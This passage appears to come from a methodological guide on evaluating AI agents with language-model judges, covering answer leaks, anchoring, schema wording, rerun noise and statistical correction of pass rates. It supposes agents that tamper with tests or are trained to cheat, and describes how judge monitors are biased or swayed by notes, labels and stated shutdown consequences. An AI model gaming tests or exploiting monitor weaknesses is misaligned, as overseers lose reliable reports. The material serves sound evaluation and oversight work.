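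Cost does decide some designs. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) used three commercial judges and dropped a fourth, Claude Sonnet 5, because of its price. But for many developers, human labelling costs more than the judge. Feng and colleagues estimate that their 19,500 short comparisons cost less than $7 with a cheap model in 2025, and would cost about $82,000 with human annotators, at 0.22 cents per token read. At that rate, labelling one 40,000-token transcript would cost $88, more than a hundred times the price of the strong judge in the example. If the strong model's better verdicts save at least ten such labels, the savings cover the cost of using it to judge all 1,000 runs.

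A single strong judge is a sensible default for a few thousand runs. For continuous monitoring, where the volume is much larger, a small judge that passes hard cases to a stronger one makes more sense. A panel is most useful for checking whether a judge favors models related to it, and two judges from different companies are better for this than five from the same company.

### When the agent is the strongest model available

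No stronger model exists to judge the best one, but a judge doesn't have to be better at everything. The limit of two depends on how accurately the judge scores, so it doesn't apply when checking the work is much easier than doing it. An agent may need hours to find a fault in a large program, while the judge only needs to run the shop's code on a basket worth 100.00. The judge also gets the whole finished run, along with test results and a diff that the agent can't rewrite.

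Narrow rubric items make the judge's task easier still, and even a rubric that the judge writes itself can help. When Feng and colleagues had judges write one rubric per question and use it for every pair of answers, the share of inconsistent verdicts fell by 16.1%. They suggest that judges otherwise change their criteria from one pair to the next. However, a judge that can't identify a correct answer may leave important criteria out of its rubric.

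A model of similar strength from a rival company is usually a better judge than the agent's own model. A slightly weaker judge with different blind spots may find more of the agent's mistakes. It will probably do worse on questions beyond its ability, where a reference answer would help more than switching judges.

A developer can also test the judge on agents with known faults. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe an open-source tool from Anthropic that generates scenarios for a chosen behaviour and measures how often and how severely a model shows it. They report that the tool's results correlate strongly with their own hand labels and reliably separate ordinary models from deliberately misaligned ones. This is good evidence that a judge can detect such behaviour without a stronger model to confirm every verdict, but weaker evidence that its exact scores are accurate,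 because a consistently lenient judge can still correlate strongly with hand labels. Deliberately misaligned models may also be easier to recognise than a capable agent with a rare fault.

There will still be some work the judge can't check, such as a new scientific argument that no available model can follow reliably, and the developer will need people to label a sample. If the judge is no more accurate than the agent, a result that would take 200 human labels without the judge still takes at least 100 with it, so the developer should pay for those labels before paying for more judge calls.

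## Reference answers and leaked answers

A judge often grades answers to hard questions much more accurately when its prompt includes the correct answer, as GPT-4o did in the test by Krumdick and colleagues. But if a prompt indicates which score to give, the judge may give that score even when the transcript contradicts it.

A reference answer is a correct answer or known outcome that the judge compares the agent's work with. An answer leak is information that reveals which score someone wants or expects but isn't evidence about the work. In the discount case, "a basket worth 100.00 should cost 90.00" is a reference answer, because the judge still has to find out what the agent's code charges. If the judge is given "We expect this agent to fail", that is an answer leak, because the judge could give a low score without reading the transcript.

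### Sorting the hard cases

To find leaks, a developer can read the judge's prompt without the transcript. If the rest already suggests a score, it probably contains a leak. The main exception is a measurement of the run itself, such as a test result.

| Information | Reference or leak | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| A correct solution | Reference | Say what has to match and what can differ |
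| A rubric | Reference, unless it predicts the result ("most agents fail this item") | Delete the predictions |
| The hidden test result | Evidence about task completion | Show it, unless the aim is to check the judge against those tests |
| The agent's name | Leak | Remove it |
| "This model was trained to cheat" | Leak | Keep it in the developer's own records |
| The experimenter's hypothesis | Leak | Keep it in the developer's own records |
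| An earlier judge's score | Leak, if the developer wants an independent second score | Combine the two scores in code |
| An example output that always shows a 2 | Leak, usually by accident | Leave it out, since the schema already sets the format |

Whether to show the judge the hidden test results depends on the developer's purpose. A judge that reads "2 hidden tests failed" will score task completion more accurately. But if the developer then reports how well the judge agrees with the hidden tests, the figure is meaningless because the judge copied the answer.

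The statement that a model was trained to cheat is the hardest case, because it may be both true and relevant. Suppose an agent repairs `pricing.py` and also changes the expected value in a test for gift cards. The change could be an honest correction or tampering. A judge that reasons well would combine its earlier belief with the evidence:

odds of tampering after reading = odds before reading × strength of the evidence

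If a tampering agent is twice as likely as an honest one to make this edit, a judge that starts with a 10% estimate of tampering ends at 18%. If the judge has read the label and starts at 80%, it ends at 89% after reading the same transcript.

A security team deciding which agents to investigate should use that label, but a researcher who wants to know whether the training changed the agent's behaviour should keep it from the judge. If the judge saw the label, it would give different scores to identical transcripts, and the difference would look like an effect of the training.

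### How references help

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 could accept a wrong solution to a math problem that it was able to solve itself. They tried reference-guided grading, in which GPT-4 first solved the problem separately and its solution was then included in the judge's prompt. GPT-4 made fewer grading mistakes with this reference.

A reference answer written by the judge is only as reliable as the judge. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) reports that the judge became much better at spotting wrong answers when its own answer was right, but its verdicts got worse when its own answer was wrong, since it could mark down correct work for disagreeing with it. This method therefore suits tasks that the judge nearly always gets right, such as working out 10% off 100.00.

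For open-ended tasks, the judge also needs instructions on how to use the reference. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that earlier prompts mostly added a reference with little guidance and did only modestly better than prompts without one. The paper proposes two kinds of instruction. Under the first, the judge picks the answer that comes closer to the reference in quality and content while still doing what the user asked. Under the second, it picks the answer more similar to the reference. The first seems safer for agents, because an agent can do a task well in a way that looks nothing like the reference.

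A reference for an agent's run can list the evidence a good run must find. *AgentVidBench* (An, Jang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 questions about videos that an agent can answer only by checking several moments. Human annotators recorded how they reached each answer, then reduced their notes to milestones. Each milestone names a piece of evidence but leaves the agent free to choose its tools. A judge compares the agent's transcript with the milestones on five qualities, including whether the agent's observations match the video.

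For the discount case, the milestones could be finding the code that applies the discount, noticing that it runs twice, and confirming the price of a basket after the repair. The judge cannot learn from these milestones alone whether this agent succeeded.

### How references mislead

When a reference answer is wrong, a judge can follow it or ignore it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* with 13 judges and four sets of factual questions. They replaced each correct reference with a wrong one and asked the judges to mark answers strictly against it. A judge that follows this instruction should pass an answer that matches the wrong reference and fail the true answer.

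Some of the wrong references were absurd, such as a person who had never played football for a question about goalkeepers. Others were plausible, such as a different goalkeeper. The table shows how often five judges followed the wrong reference on SciQ, a set of science questions. With the correct reference, each judge was right at least 91% of the time.

| Judge | Random wrong reference | Plausible wrong reference |
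|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3 30B with reasoning | 85.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4o | 49.8% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3 30B | 49.3% | 72.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36.2% | 78.8% |

Lee, Hwang and colleagues treat the low figures as failures because these judges didn't follow their instructions and relied on what they had learned in training. This is a problem when the developer has information the model lacks, such as a pricing rule that changed last week. But the judges followed references more faithfully on questions whose answers change quickly, perhaps because they had learned less firm answers to those questions.

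GPT-5 followed the wrong reference in 95% to 100% of cases across all four sets, so a mistake in a developer's answer key would make its scores wrong too. Real mistakes are usually plausible, and even the weaker judges tended to follow plausible wrong references.

Changing the prompt helped only partly. With random references, a firmer instruction reduced GPT-4o's drop in accuracy on SciQ from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but step-by-step reasoning increased it to 66.2 points. With plausible references, step-by-step reasoning reduced the drop from 22.0 to 17.8 points.

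Incomplete references are probably more common than wrong ones. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), annotators found 26 factually correct answers that had been labeled wrong based on the references. Judges given only the references scored these answers between 0.29 and 0.34 on average, while judges given retrieved facts scored them between 0.65 and 0.78. Among 624 answers, pass/fail judging against references wrongly passed 5 and wrongly failed 66. So a match with the reference is good evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is wrong.

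A judge can also fail an agent whose answer matches the reference but whose explanation differs. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes an agent that had to find invalid clauses in a services agreement. The agent identified a revenue target that didn't belong there, as did the human reference. The agent's reason was that the contractor couldn't control revenue, while the reference's reason was that the document was the wrong type of contract for such a target. The judge failed the agent because of this difference.

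A developer can avoid much of this by writing references that describe the correct results. In the discount case, if the reference gives the correct prices for five baskets, the judge can accept any repair that produces them. A judge given one particular edit to `pricing.py` as the reference may mark down an equally good repair in another function.

### A note from an expert who was wrong

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of expectations in agent judging. The four judges had the agent's transcript and could use tools to inspect the finished work. The tasks covered files, databases, web research, terminal commands and bug repairs, and each had a known outcome.

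The researchers had each judge score a run three times and took the majority as its normal verdict. They then repeated the process with an added note that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and was confident of the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that had been right, depending on the judge and the tasks. A few of these would have changed in a rerun without the note, though taking the majority of three should keep that number small.

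In one run, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. Without the note, the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, confirmed that all 200 were there and marked the run as a pass. With the note, it ran much the same checks and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but marked the run as a failure, explaining, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence."

Three models compared each harmful change with the judge's original run. They classified 67% of Sonnet's harmful changes and about 75% of Claude Opus 4.7's as this kind of deference, in which the judge finds the right answer and then abandons it. The two open-weight judges more often stopped checking too early or made up a reason to agree with the note.

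Brown and colleagues also report that the note changed more verdicts when the Claude judges took more turns. They conclude that telling these judges to look harder won't fix the problem. The correlations were weak (0.21 and 0.23), and difficult runs may both take more turns and leave more room for doubt.

The wording made a large difference. Using Sonnet alone, the researchers asked which types of error a failed run contained and varied the note:

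- Claiming that an error was present had far more effect than asking the judge to check for it.
- "Definitely" had more effect than "might".
- A domain expert had more effect than an earlier language-model judge.
- Naming a source without making a claim had about as much effect as an irrelevant sentence of the same length.

On four of the five sets of tasks, notes that predicted failure overturned more correct verdicts than notes that predicted success. The exception was SWE-bench Verified, where the transcripts often showed passing tests.

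The judges had direct evidence, such as 200 records in a table, and a sensible reviewer would trust that over an expert's unexplained verdict. One could defend their deference, because a confident expert is normally worth listening to and nothing in the prompt indicated that this one was wrong. But even if the deference were reasonable, the score would partly measure the expert's opinion, which the developer already had.

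### Earlier scores, authors and consequences

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether leaving an earlier score in the prompt affects a judge's score. Eight judges scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5 and returned JSON. In one condition, the prompt also said the text was a revision, gave an attempt number, and listed a "prior score". That score was a random number below the pass mark of 4, so it carried no information about the text.

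Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores with the extra lines. The average drop was 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but only 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. For Claude, the share of scores at or above the pass mark fell by 22 percentage points. Scores for the five code reviews changed least, by 0.05 points on average, while those for the stories, summaries and factual answers changed by about 0.3. This is mildly reassuring for coding agents, although the texts were short and were not transcripts.

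The presence of an earlier score may matter more than its value. On one story, GPT-4.1 gave an average of 5.00 without the extra lines and 4.36 with them, and changing the prior score from 1.0 to 3.9 made almost no difference. Perhaps the extra lines lowered the average by implying that someone had already rejected the text. The experiment can't separate the effect of the score from that of the attempt number, because both appeared together.

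A wrong label in the prompt can also make a judge less accurate at assigning categories. Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-4.1 check 219 marketing messages against a company's rules. Its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5% when the prompt included a wrong earlier label.

False information about who wrote an answer, or when, can change a verdict too. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, had six judges choose between two labelled answers, then swapped the labels. On factual questions, where an old answer might really be out of date, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when it was labelled 2025 and the other 1950 than when the dates were swapped. For creative writing the gap was still 16 points, and for Claude 3 Haiku it was 71. The judges also tended to prefer answers labelled as an expert's over those labelled as an ordinary person's,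 and both over those labelled as a language model's.

Someone reading the explanations would have noticed little of this. The dates never appeared in GPT-4o's explanations. They appeared in 46% of Gemma 3 27B's explanations for factual questions and in none for creative writing.

The stated consequences of a verdict may also influence the judge. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) had three judges label 1,520 fixed responses as safe or unsafe. Some prompts added that low scores would lead to the evaluated model being retrained or permanently shut down, or that high scores would lead to its release to millions of users. The largest change was for subtly harmful responses. DeepSeek-R1 32B called 33.1% of them unsafe with the neutral prompt and 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to release. A keyword search of its reasoning found no mention of the consequences.

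Most of the other changes were only a few points, and some were in the opposite direction. The researchers report that 58 of 72 results were lenient, but that count includes results with no change. Some results could not become more lenient because the judge had already called none of those responses unsafe. DeepSeek-R1 ran at temperature 0.6, so part of its shift may be chance. The study is reasonable evidence of a small lenient tendency in these judges, which are not current frontier models.

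No judge in these experiments was told that the agent had been trained to cheat, or which result the researcher hoped to find. The closest comparison is the expert's note, which suggests that a definite statement from a trusted source will lower scores. Telling the judge about the agent's training may have a smaller effect, because that describes the model and doesn't establish what it did in this run. I expect it to matter most for ambiguous transcripts, like the one with the edited gift-card test.

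The evidence on example scores is also indirect. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) put one scored example in the prompt before the judge scored four answers from 1 to 10. The judge picked the best answer in 71.7% of cases with no example, 72.4% with a good example and 73.8% with a bad one. When the judge scored each answer eight times and the researchers averaged the scores, the bad example added only 0.2 points.

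These figures show that an example can slightly improve a ranking, but they can't reveal a leak. If the example lowered all four scores by a point, the best answer would still come first. A developer who reports average scores needs to vary the example's score and check whether the average changes with it. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* uses this kind of design, with reference answers scored from 1 to 5.

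### Hints in the schema

The judge reads the schema as part of its input and writes the field names into its output. Just before it generates a number, it may have written `"deception_severity":`, which suggests that there was deception and that only its severity is in question.

*Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (Le, April 2026) measured how much a field name can matter. Seven small open-weight models solved mathematics problems in JSON, with one field for reasoning and one for the answer. Le changed the name of the reasoning field from `steps` to a full instruction to solve the problem step by step and show all the reasoning. The fields, their order and the decoding software stayed the same.

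| Model and problems | Neutral name | Instruction in the enforced schema only | Instruction in the prompt and the schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, grade-school | 81.3% | 89.1% | 88.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, grade-school | 60.5% | 48.5% | 68.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, competition | 41.8% | 24.0% | 47.4% |

The new field name helped some models and hurt others. The two large losses disappeared when the prompt used the same field name that the software enforced, so the earlier mismatch may have confused the models. Many of the other differences on competition problems were too small to be conclusive.

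Le tested problem solving, not judging, and the long name was an instruction, not a hint about the answer. The study shows that a field name can change what a model writes next. It doesn't show that `deception_severity` raises a judge's scores, or by how much, but a neutral name costs nothing. These are some leaks that a schema can contain, with safer versions:

| Part of the schema | Leading version | Safer version |
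|---|---|---|
| Field name | `deception_severity` | `report_accuracy` |
| Scale | 1 = slightly deceptive, 10 = extremely deceptive | 0 = no false claims, with higher scores for more serious ones |
| Description | "How badly did the agent mislead the user?" | "How well do the report's claims match the transcript?" |
| Default value | `"default": 2` | No default |

A scale with no value for "none" can record a problem that the judge didn't find. Suppose a judge scores an honest report for deception and would give it 0 with probability 0.80, 1 with probability 0.15 and 2 with probability 0.05. The average is 0.25. If the schema starts at 1, the software blocks the 0 and divides the other probabilities by 0.20, which gives 0.75 and 0.25. The average becomes 1.25, and every possible score records some deception. A scale that starts at 1 is fine if 1 means that the behaviour is absent.

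The judge may read a default score as the normal one, and the developer's code may insert it when a score is missing. If the default is 2, a judge's refusal to give a score would then enter the average as a 2.

### Safeguards and their limits

The simplest protection is to leave the leak out. A script can replace the agent's name and remove labels from the prompt, but transcripts contain less obvious clues, such as a folder called `cheat_run_07` or a name in a code commit. An agent's writing style can also identify it, and no script will remove that reliably. (A judge that favours the style of a related model, because of preference leakage, can do so without any label.)

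Some clues are also evidence. If the user told the agent to change the test because the shop had introduced a double discount, entry 4 was right, and the judge needs to see that request. A system prompt with an instruction to hide mistakes reveals the experimental condition but doesn't affect whether the final report is true. The developer can remove the prompt when the judge scores the report's accuracy and include it when the judge separately scores whether the agent followed its instructions.

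The judge should score each run in a separate call, so that one score can't influence the next. Scoring runs from all conditions in random order also protects the comparison if the provider changes the model partway through. Shuffling doesn't help if each prompt still includes the condition's name.

Warning the judge about leaked answers is less dependable than removing them. Brown and colleagues added a line telling Sonnet that earlier reviews might be unreliable and to reach its own conclusion. The share of correct verdicts that the note overturned fell from 18% to 5%. This result may be optimistic, because the researchers knew which kind of note the judge would see. In the test with marketing messages, GPT-4.1 with a warning was 74.4% accurate whether or not it saw the wrong labels. But when the same model scored a summary, the earlier scores lowered its average score by 0.46 points with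 a warning and 0.43 without one. Asking for step-by-step analysis increased the drop to 0.63.

Brown and colleagues argue against hiding all such context, because the note also corrected 30% of Sonnet's wrong verdicts. That figure needs care. The note always contradicted the judge, so whenever the judge was wrong, the note was right. Suppose the judge is right with probability a. Contradicting it every time would then change its accuracy by

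0.30 × (1 − a) − 0.18 × a

This is positive only if a is below 0.625. For a judge that is right 80% of the time, the notes would lower accuracy by 8.4 percentage points. Real reviewers will often agree with the judge and may be right more often than it is, so their opinions are useful, but the developer can collect them separately and combine them with the judge's score afterwards.

References need a different safeguard, because removing them can make the judge much worse. The developer can have the judge score the run without the reference, store that score, and then have the judge score the run again in a second call that includes the reference. If the judge gives the discount case a 4 at first and a 1 after reading the correct prices, the reference has helped it find a mistake. If a score drops and the explanation mentions only a difference in wording, the reference may be too narrow,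 and a person should look at the run.

The two scores have to come from separate calls, since a judge that has already read the reference can't give an independent first score. This roughly doubles the cost. If the task is beyond the judge's ability, the first score may be little better than a guess, and the second can still be wrong because the reference is wrong. When the two scores disagree, someone has to decide which one is right.

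### A swap test with false labels

A developer can measure a leak by attaching false labels to real transcripts. The work stays the same and only the label changes, so a consistent change in the average score must come from the label. Marioriyad and colleagues did this with pairs of answers, and the same idea works for pointwise scores:

1. Collect transcripts from both agents and remove the real clues to their identity.
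2. Score every transcript once with the label "ordinary agent" and once with "agent trained to cheat", in separate calls and in random order.
3. For each transcript, subtract the first score from the second.
4. Average the differences.

As a formula, with n transcripts:

leak = (1/n) × Σ (score labelled "trained to cheat" − score labelled "ordinary")

Suppose a developer has 50 runs of the discount task from an ordinary coding agent and 50 from one trained to cheat. The judge scores report accuracy from 1 to 5. These average scores are invented:

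| Transcripts | Labelled "ordinary" | Labelled "trained to cheat" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 4.2 | 3.6 | −0.6 |
| Agent trained to cheat | 3.1 | 2.3 | −0.8 |

With the true labels, the developer would have reported a difference of 1.9 points (4.2 versus 2.3). When both agents carry the same label, the difference is 1.1 or 1.3 points, which averages 1.2. The leak is −0.7, the average of the two changes, so 0.7 of the 1.9 points, or 37%, came from the label rather than the reports.

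The developer should also check that the leak is larger than chance. If the 100 differences have a standard deviation of 1.0, the standard error of their average is 1.0/√100, or 0.1. The 95% interval then runs from about −0.9 to −0.5, which excludes zero.

A leaked label can affect scores even when the average change is near zero. It might lower scores for ambiguous reports and raise them for others, perhaps because an honest report seems more impressive from an agent with a bad reputation. The developer should therefore count how many scores change when the label changes, and compare that with how many change when the judge scores the same transcript twice under the same label.

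The test also covers only the label that the developer chose. A judge that recognises an agent by its style will still recognise it under a false label. If a transcript clearly contradicts its label, the judge may ignore the label, and the test will then underestimate the effect of a true label.

The same design can test other suspected leaks. To test a field name, the developer can score each transcript twice, once with the field named `deception_severity` and once with it named `item_2`, keeping the description and scale the same. To test an example output, the developer can change the example's score from 2 to 4 and see whether the judge's average score rises.

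## How to check and correct the scores

To tell whether a false label changed a score, a developer needs to know how often the score would have changed anyway. The developer can measure this by rerunning the judge on the same, unaltered transcripts. Repeatable scores can still be wrong, so the developer also needs some human verdicts to measure the judge's errors.

### Running the judge again

The flip rate is the share of pairs of identical re-runs that give different verdicts. Suppose a judge reads one transcript ten times and passes it seven times. Ten runs form 45 pairs, and the verdicts differ in 7 × 3 = 21 of them, so the flip rate for this transcript is 21/45, or 47%. If nine other transcripts each get the same verdict in every run, the average flip rate across all ten is 4.7%. A low average can therefore hide a few transcripts whose verdicts are close to random.

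After the pilot, in which many verdicts could not be parsed, Ayyagari measured flip rates for four judges at temperature 0. Each judge evaluated the same stored answers from ten models, repeating the evaluation ten times. On Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 (another set of user requests), the judge compared each answer with one from a fixed reference model. On MT-Bench, the judge scored each answer from 1 to 10, and a flip there means a change in which of two models scored higher on a question.

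| Judge | Arena-Hard flips | AlpacaEval 2 flips | MT-Bench flips (first turn) | Average MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% | 7.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% | 9.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% | 8.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | Not completed | 14.71% | 7.64 |

Gemini changed its verdict at least once on 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons, and the flip rate within that group was 39.6%. Multiplying the two gives the overall flip rate of 4.94% in the table, apart from rounding. The rate within the group, which reflects how evenly a judge's verdicts split, was between 34% and 40% for every judge on both comparison benchmarks. The judges therefore differed mainly in how many comparisons they changed their verdict on.

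Verdicts can change even at temperature 0 because the token probabilities can shift slightly between runs. The arithmetic may depend on the hardware and on which other requests the provider is processing at the same time. Ayyagari considers these the likely causes but didn't test them. Ayyagari also didn't turn off caching, so the provider may have returned stored answers instead of computing new ones. The measured rates of changed verdicts are therefore minimums, and caching may partly explain why Haiku's verdicts were steady.

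Gemini's overall rankings were mostly stable. Its top one, top three and top five contained the same models in all ten re-runs, and no model went from beating the reference model to losing to it. Further down, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B had win rates of 39.6% and 39.3% on AlpacaEval 2, and their order reversed in four of the ten re-runs. Sonnet 4.5's rankings were less stable. Its top three on Arena-Hard differed in at least half of the pairs of re-runs.

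Changing the judge affected the results more than re-running the same judge. Ayyagari listed 15 expected orderings, such as Claude Opus 4.5 beating Opus 4.1. Twelve held in every Gemini re-run, but only eight in every re-run of every judge that tested them. Some of the disagreement may come from the answers, since a length limit had cut off about 13% of those on Arena-Hard.

*The Stability Trap* (2026) examined judges that check whether a model followed its instructions, and found that their verdicts can be stable even when their reasoning is fragile. The paper recommends using code for every check that code can do. In the discount case, that would include checking the price of a basket and whether the agent edited `test_pricing.py`.

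### Noise from the judge and noise from the tasks

Re-running a judge measures only the judge's own noise. The choice of prompts adds more, because a different 500 would have produced a somewhat different ranking. Ayyagari estimated both by bootstrapping, which meant drawing 20,000 new sets of prompts at random from the original ones, with repeats allowed, and recomputing the ranking for each set. Ayyagari counted two neighbours in the ranking as separable if the higher one stayed ahead in at least 95% of the draws.

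Ten models form nine neighbouring pairs. The table shows how many of the nine were not separable on Arena-Hard:

| Judge | Judge noise alone | Choice of prompts alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 7 | 7 |

The judge's noise mostly affected pairs that the choice of prompts had already made hard to separate. Even if the judge had never flipped its verdict, five to seven of the nine pairs would have stayed unresolved. These counts depend on how similar the ten models are, so they don't apply to other leaderboards.

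The same reasoning tells a developer how to spend a budget. With n tasks and R judge runs per task, the variance of the average score is

(variance between tasks + judge variance / R) / n

Suppose an agent passes 64% of its tasks and the judge's flip rate is 6%. A single pass/fail verdict then has a variance of 0.64 × 0.36, or 0.23. The judge contributes half its flip rate, or 0.03, to that variance, and the tasks contribute the other 0.20.

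| Design | Judge calls | Standard error of the pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, judged once | 100 | 4.8 points |
| 100 tasks, judged ten times | 1,000 | 4.5 points |
| 1,000 tasks, judged once | 1,000 | 1.5 points |

For the same budget, adding new tasks helps much more than repeated judging, although new tasks also require new agent runs. The developer still needs to repeat the judging on a sample to measure the flip rate, which was 6% here.

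Agents also vary from run to run. Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Agent-ValueBench*, a benchmark that tests which values agents favour when two values conflict. When the judge scored the same transcripts five times, a value score typically moved by about 0.12 points out of 10. Rerunning the agents moved the scores by 0.31. Ayyagari's study kept the models' answers fixed, so it does not measure the variation between runs.

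### Agreement with people

No person scored the answers in Ayyagari's study, so it can't show which of the four judges was right. The usual check is to have people score a sample of the same work and count how often the judge agrees with them. Norman and colleagues point out that this count makes judges look better than they are, because it includes agreement by chance.

Suppose a person and a judge each pass 90 of 100 agent runs and agree on 90 of them:

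| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Person passes** | 85 | 5 |
| **Person fails** | 5 | 5 |

An agreement rate of 90% sounds good, but the judge passed half of the runs that the person failed. If the two had given their verdicts independently, both would have passed a run with probability 0.9 × 0.9 and both would have failed it with probability 0.1 × 0.1. They would therefore have agreed 82% of the time by chance, so Cohen's kappa is only 0.44:

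κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A lower agreement rate can be more impressive if less agreement is expected by chance. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik tested ways of reducing judges' biases, and the best set-up reached 71.0% agreement with a kappa of 0.549, which implies that chance agreement was only about 36%.

A weakness of kappa is that it depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose a judge passes 90% of good runs and fails 80% of bad ones. Its kappa is 0.70 if half of the runs are good but 0.39 if 95% are good, even though its error rates on good and bad runs haven't changed. It's therefore safer to also report the judge's sensitivity (the share of good runs it passes) and specificity (the share of bad runs it fails).

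In *Agent-ValueBench*, Dong and colleagues compared the judge's scores with human scores on 100 transcripts, chosen to cover different models, levels of difficulty and ranges of judge scores. Three psychologists independently scored each transcript using the judge's rubric, giving each item 0, 1 or 2 and recording their evidence. They didn't know which model had produced a transcript or how the judge had scored it. Raters who have seen the judge's score may move their own towards it, just as judges move their scores towards an expert's note.

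The judge's score exactly matched the human score on 91.8% of 1,080 rubric items. The average difference was 0.09 points, so nearly all the disagreements were by a single point. Dong and colleagues don't give a kappa for this figure. Kappa would be about 0.88 if the three scores were equally common, but about 0.76 if the judge and the humans each gave a 2 to 80% of the items and split the rest evenly between the other two scores.

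In the most common disagreement, the psychologists gave a 1 and the judge gave a 2, giving full credit for partly met criteria. This may be partly because the psychologists were instructed to choose the lower defensible score when the evidence was ambiguous. Even so, the error makes the agent look better to its developer than it is.

### When the people disagree

Human verdicts contain errors too, and these can make a good judge look bad. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 runs are good and a perfect judge scores all of them. The human reviewers are wrong about 5% of the good runs and 5% of the bad ones, so they fail 45 good runs and 95 bad ones. The perfect judge fails only 95 of those 140 runs, so its specificity appears to be 68%. Bad runs are rare here, so the few good runs that reviewers wrongly fail make up a large share of all the runs they fail.

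The remedy is to have at least two people score each run in the sample and to publish how often they agree. Dong and colleagues did this with three. The reliability of the psychologists' average score was 0.86, on a scale where 1 is perfect. By a standard formula, that implies about 0.67 for a single psychologist:

0.86 / (3 − 2 × 0.86) = 0.67

The judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the average of the three raters' scores. Comparing the judge's scores with only one rater's would probably have produced a lower correlation.

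How a developer should handle a disagreement between reviewers depends on its cause. If one reviewer overlooked entry 4 in the discount transcript, a discussion will settle it. If two reviewers disagree about whether a complete repair that breaks the gift cards deserves a pass, the rubric is unclear and needs rewriting. Even with a clear rubric, reviewers will still disagree about some things, such as whether a report is tactful. A majority verdict would hide that disagreement, so the developer can instead record the share of reviewers who passed the run, such as 2/3, and evaluate the judge by how well it predicts that share.

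### Correcting a pass rate

Once a developer knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, ordinary algebra can correct its pass rate. Let θ be the true pass rate, p the judge's pass rate, q₁ its sensitivity and q₀ its specificity. The judge passes good runs at the rate q₁ and bad runs at the rate 1 − q₀, so

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. With a judge pass rate of 0.70, a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, the formula gives a true pass rate of 0.50/0.70, or about 0.71.

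That correction is tiny because the judge's two kinds of error nearly cancel out. In 1,000 runs, it wrongly fails about 71 good ones and wrongly passes about 57 bad ones. The same judge is much more misleading for weaker and stronger agents:

| Judge's pass rate | Corrected pass rate |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.14 |
| 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 |

An agent that appears to pass 30% of its tasks really passes 15%. The judge also shrinks the measured gaps between agents, so a true gap of 10 percentage points appears as 7.

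### How certain the corrected rate is

The developer doesn't know the sensitivity and specificity exactly, because they come from a limited number of human labels. Suppose the judge scores 1,000 runs, and people label another 100 runs chosen at random, of which 71 are good and 29 are bad. For n judged runs, m₁ good labelled runs and m₀ bad ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

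[p(1 − p)/n + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀] / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)²

The first term is the uncertainty from the judged runs, and the other two come from the human sample. The 95% interval is 0.61 to 0.82 with all three terms, compared with 0.67 to 0.75 if only the first is counted. Judging a million runs would only narrow the interval from 10.1 points in each direction to 9.3.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues simulated a similar judge 10,000 times for each of 21 true pass rates. Intervals based on the judge's raw pass rate almost never contained the true pass rate, except at a few rates where the judge's errors cancelled out. Intervals from the full formula, with small adjustments for limited samples, contained it about 95% of the time.

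If the developer ignored the judge and used the pass rate of the 100 labelled runs, the interval would extend 8.9 points each way, which is narrower than the corrected interval, so the judge may not have been worth using. Lee, Zeng and colleagues derive a condition which implies that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be above about 85% before this correction can improve on the human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of users' votes between pairs of answers, met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

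### When the correction makes things worse

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes two main ways the correction can fail. One is that the judge is weak. The formula divides by Youden's J, q₁ + q₀ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad runs equally often. If J is 0.1, a one-percentage-point error in the judge's pass rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate.

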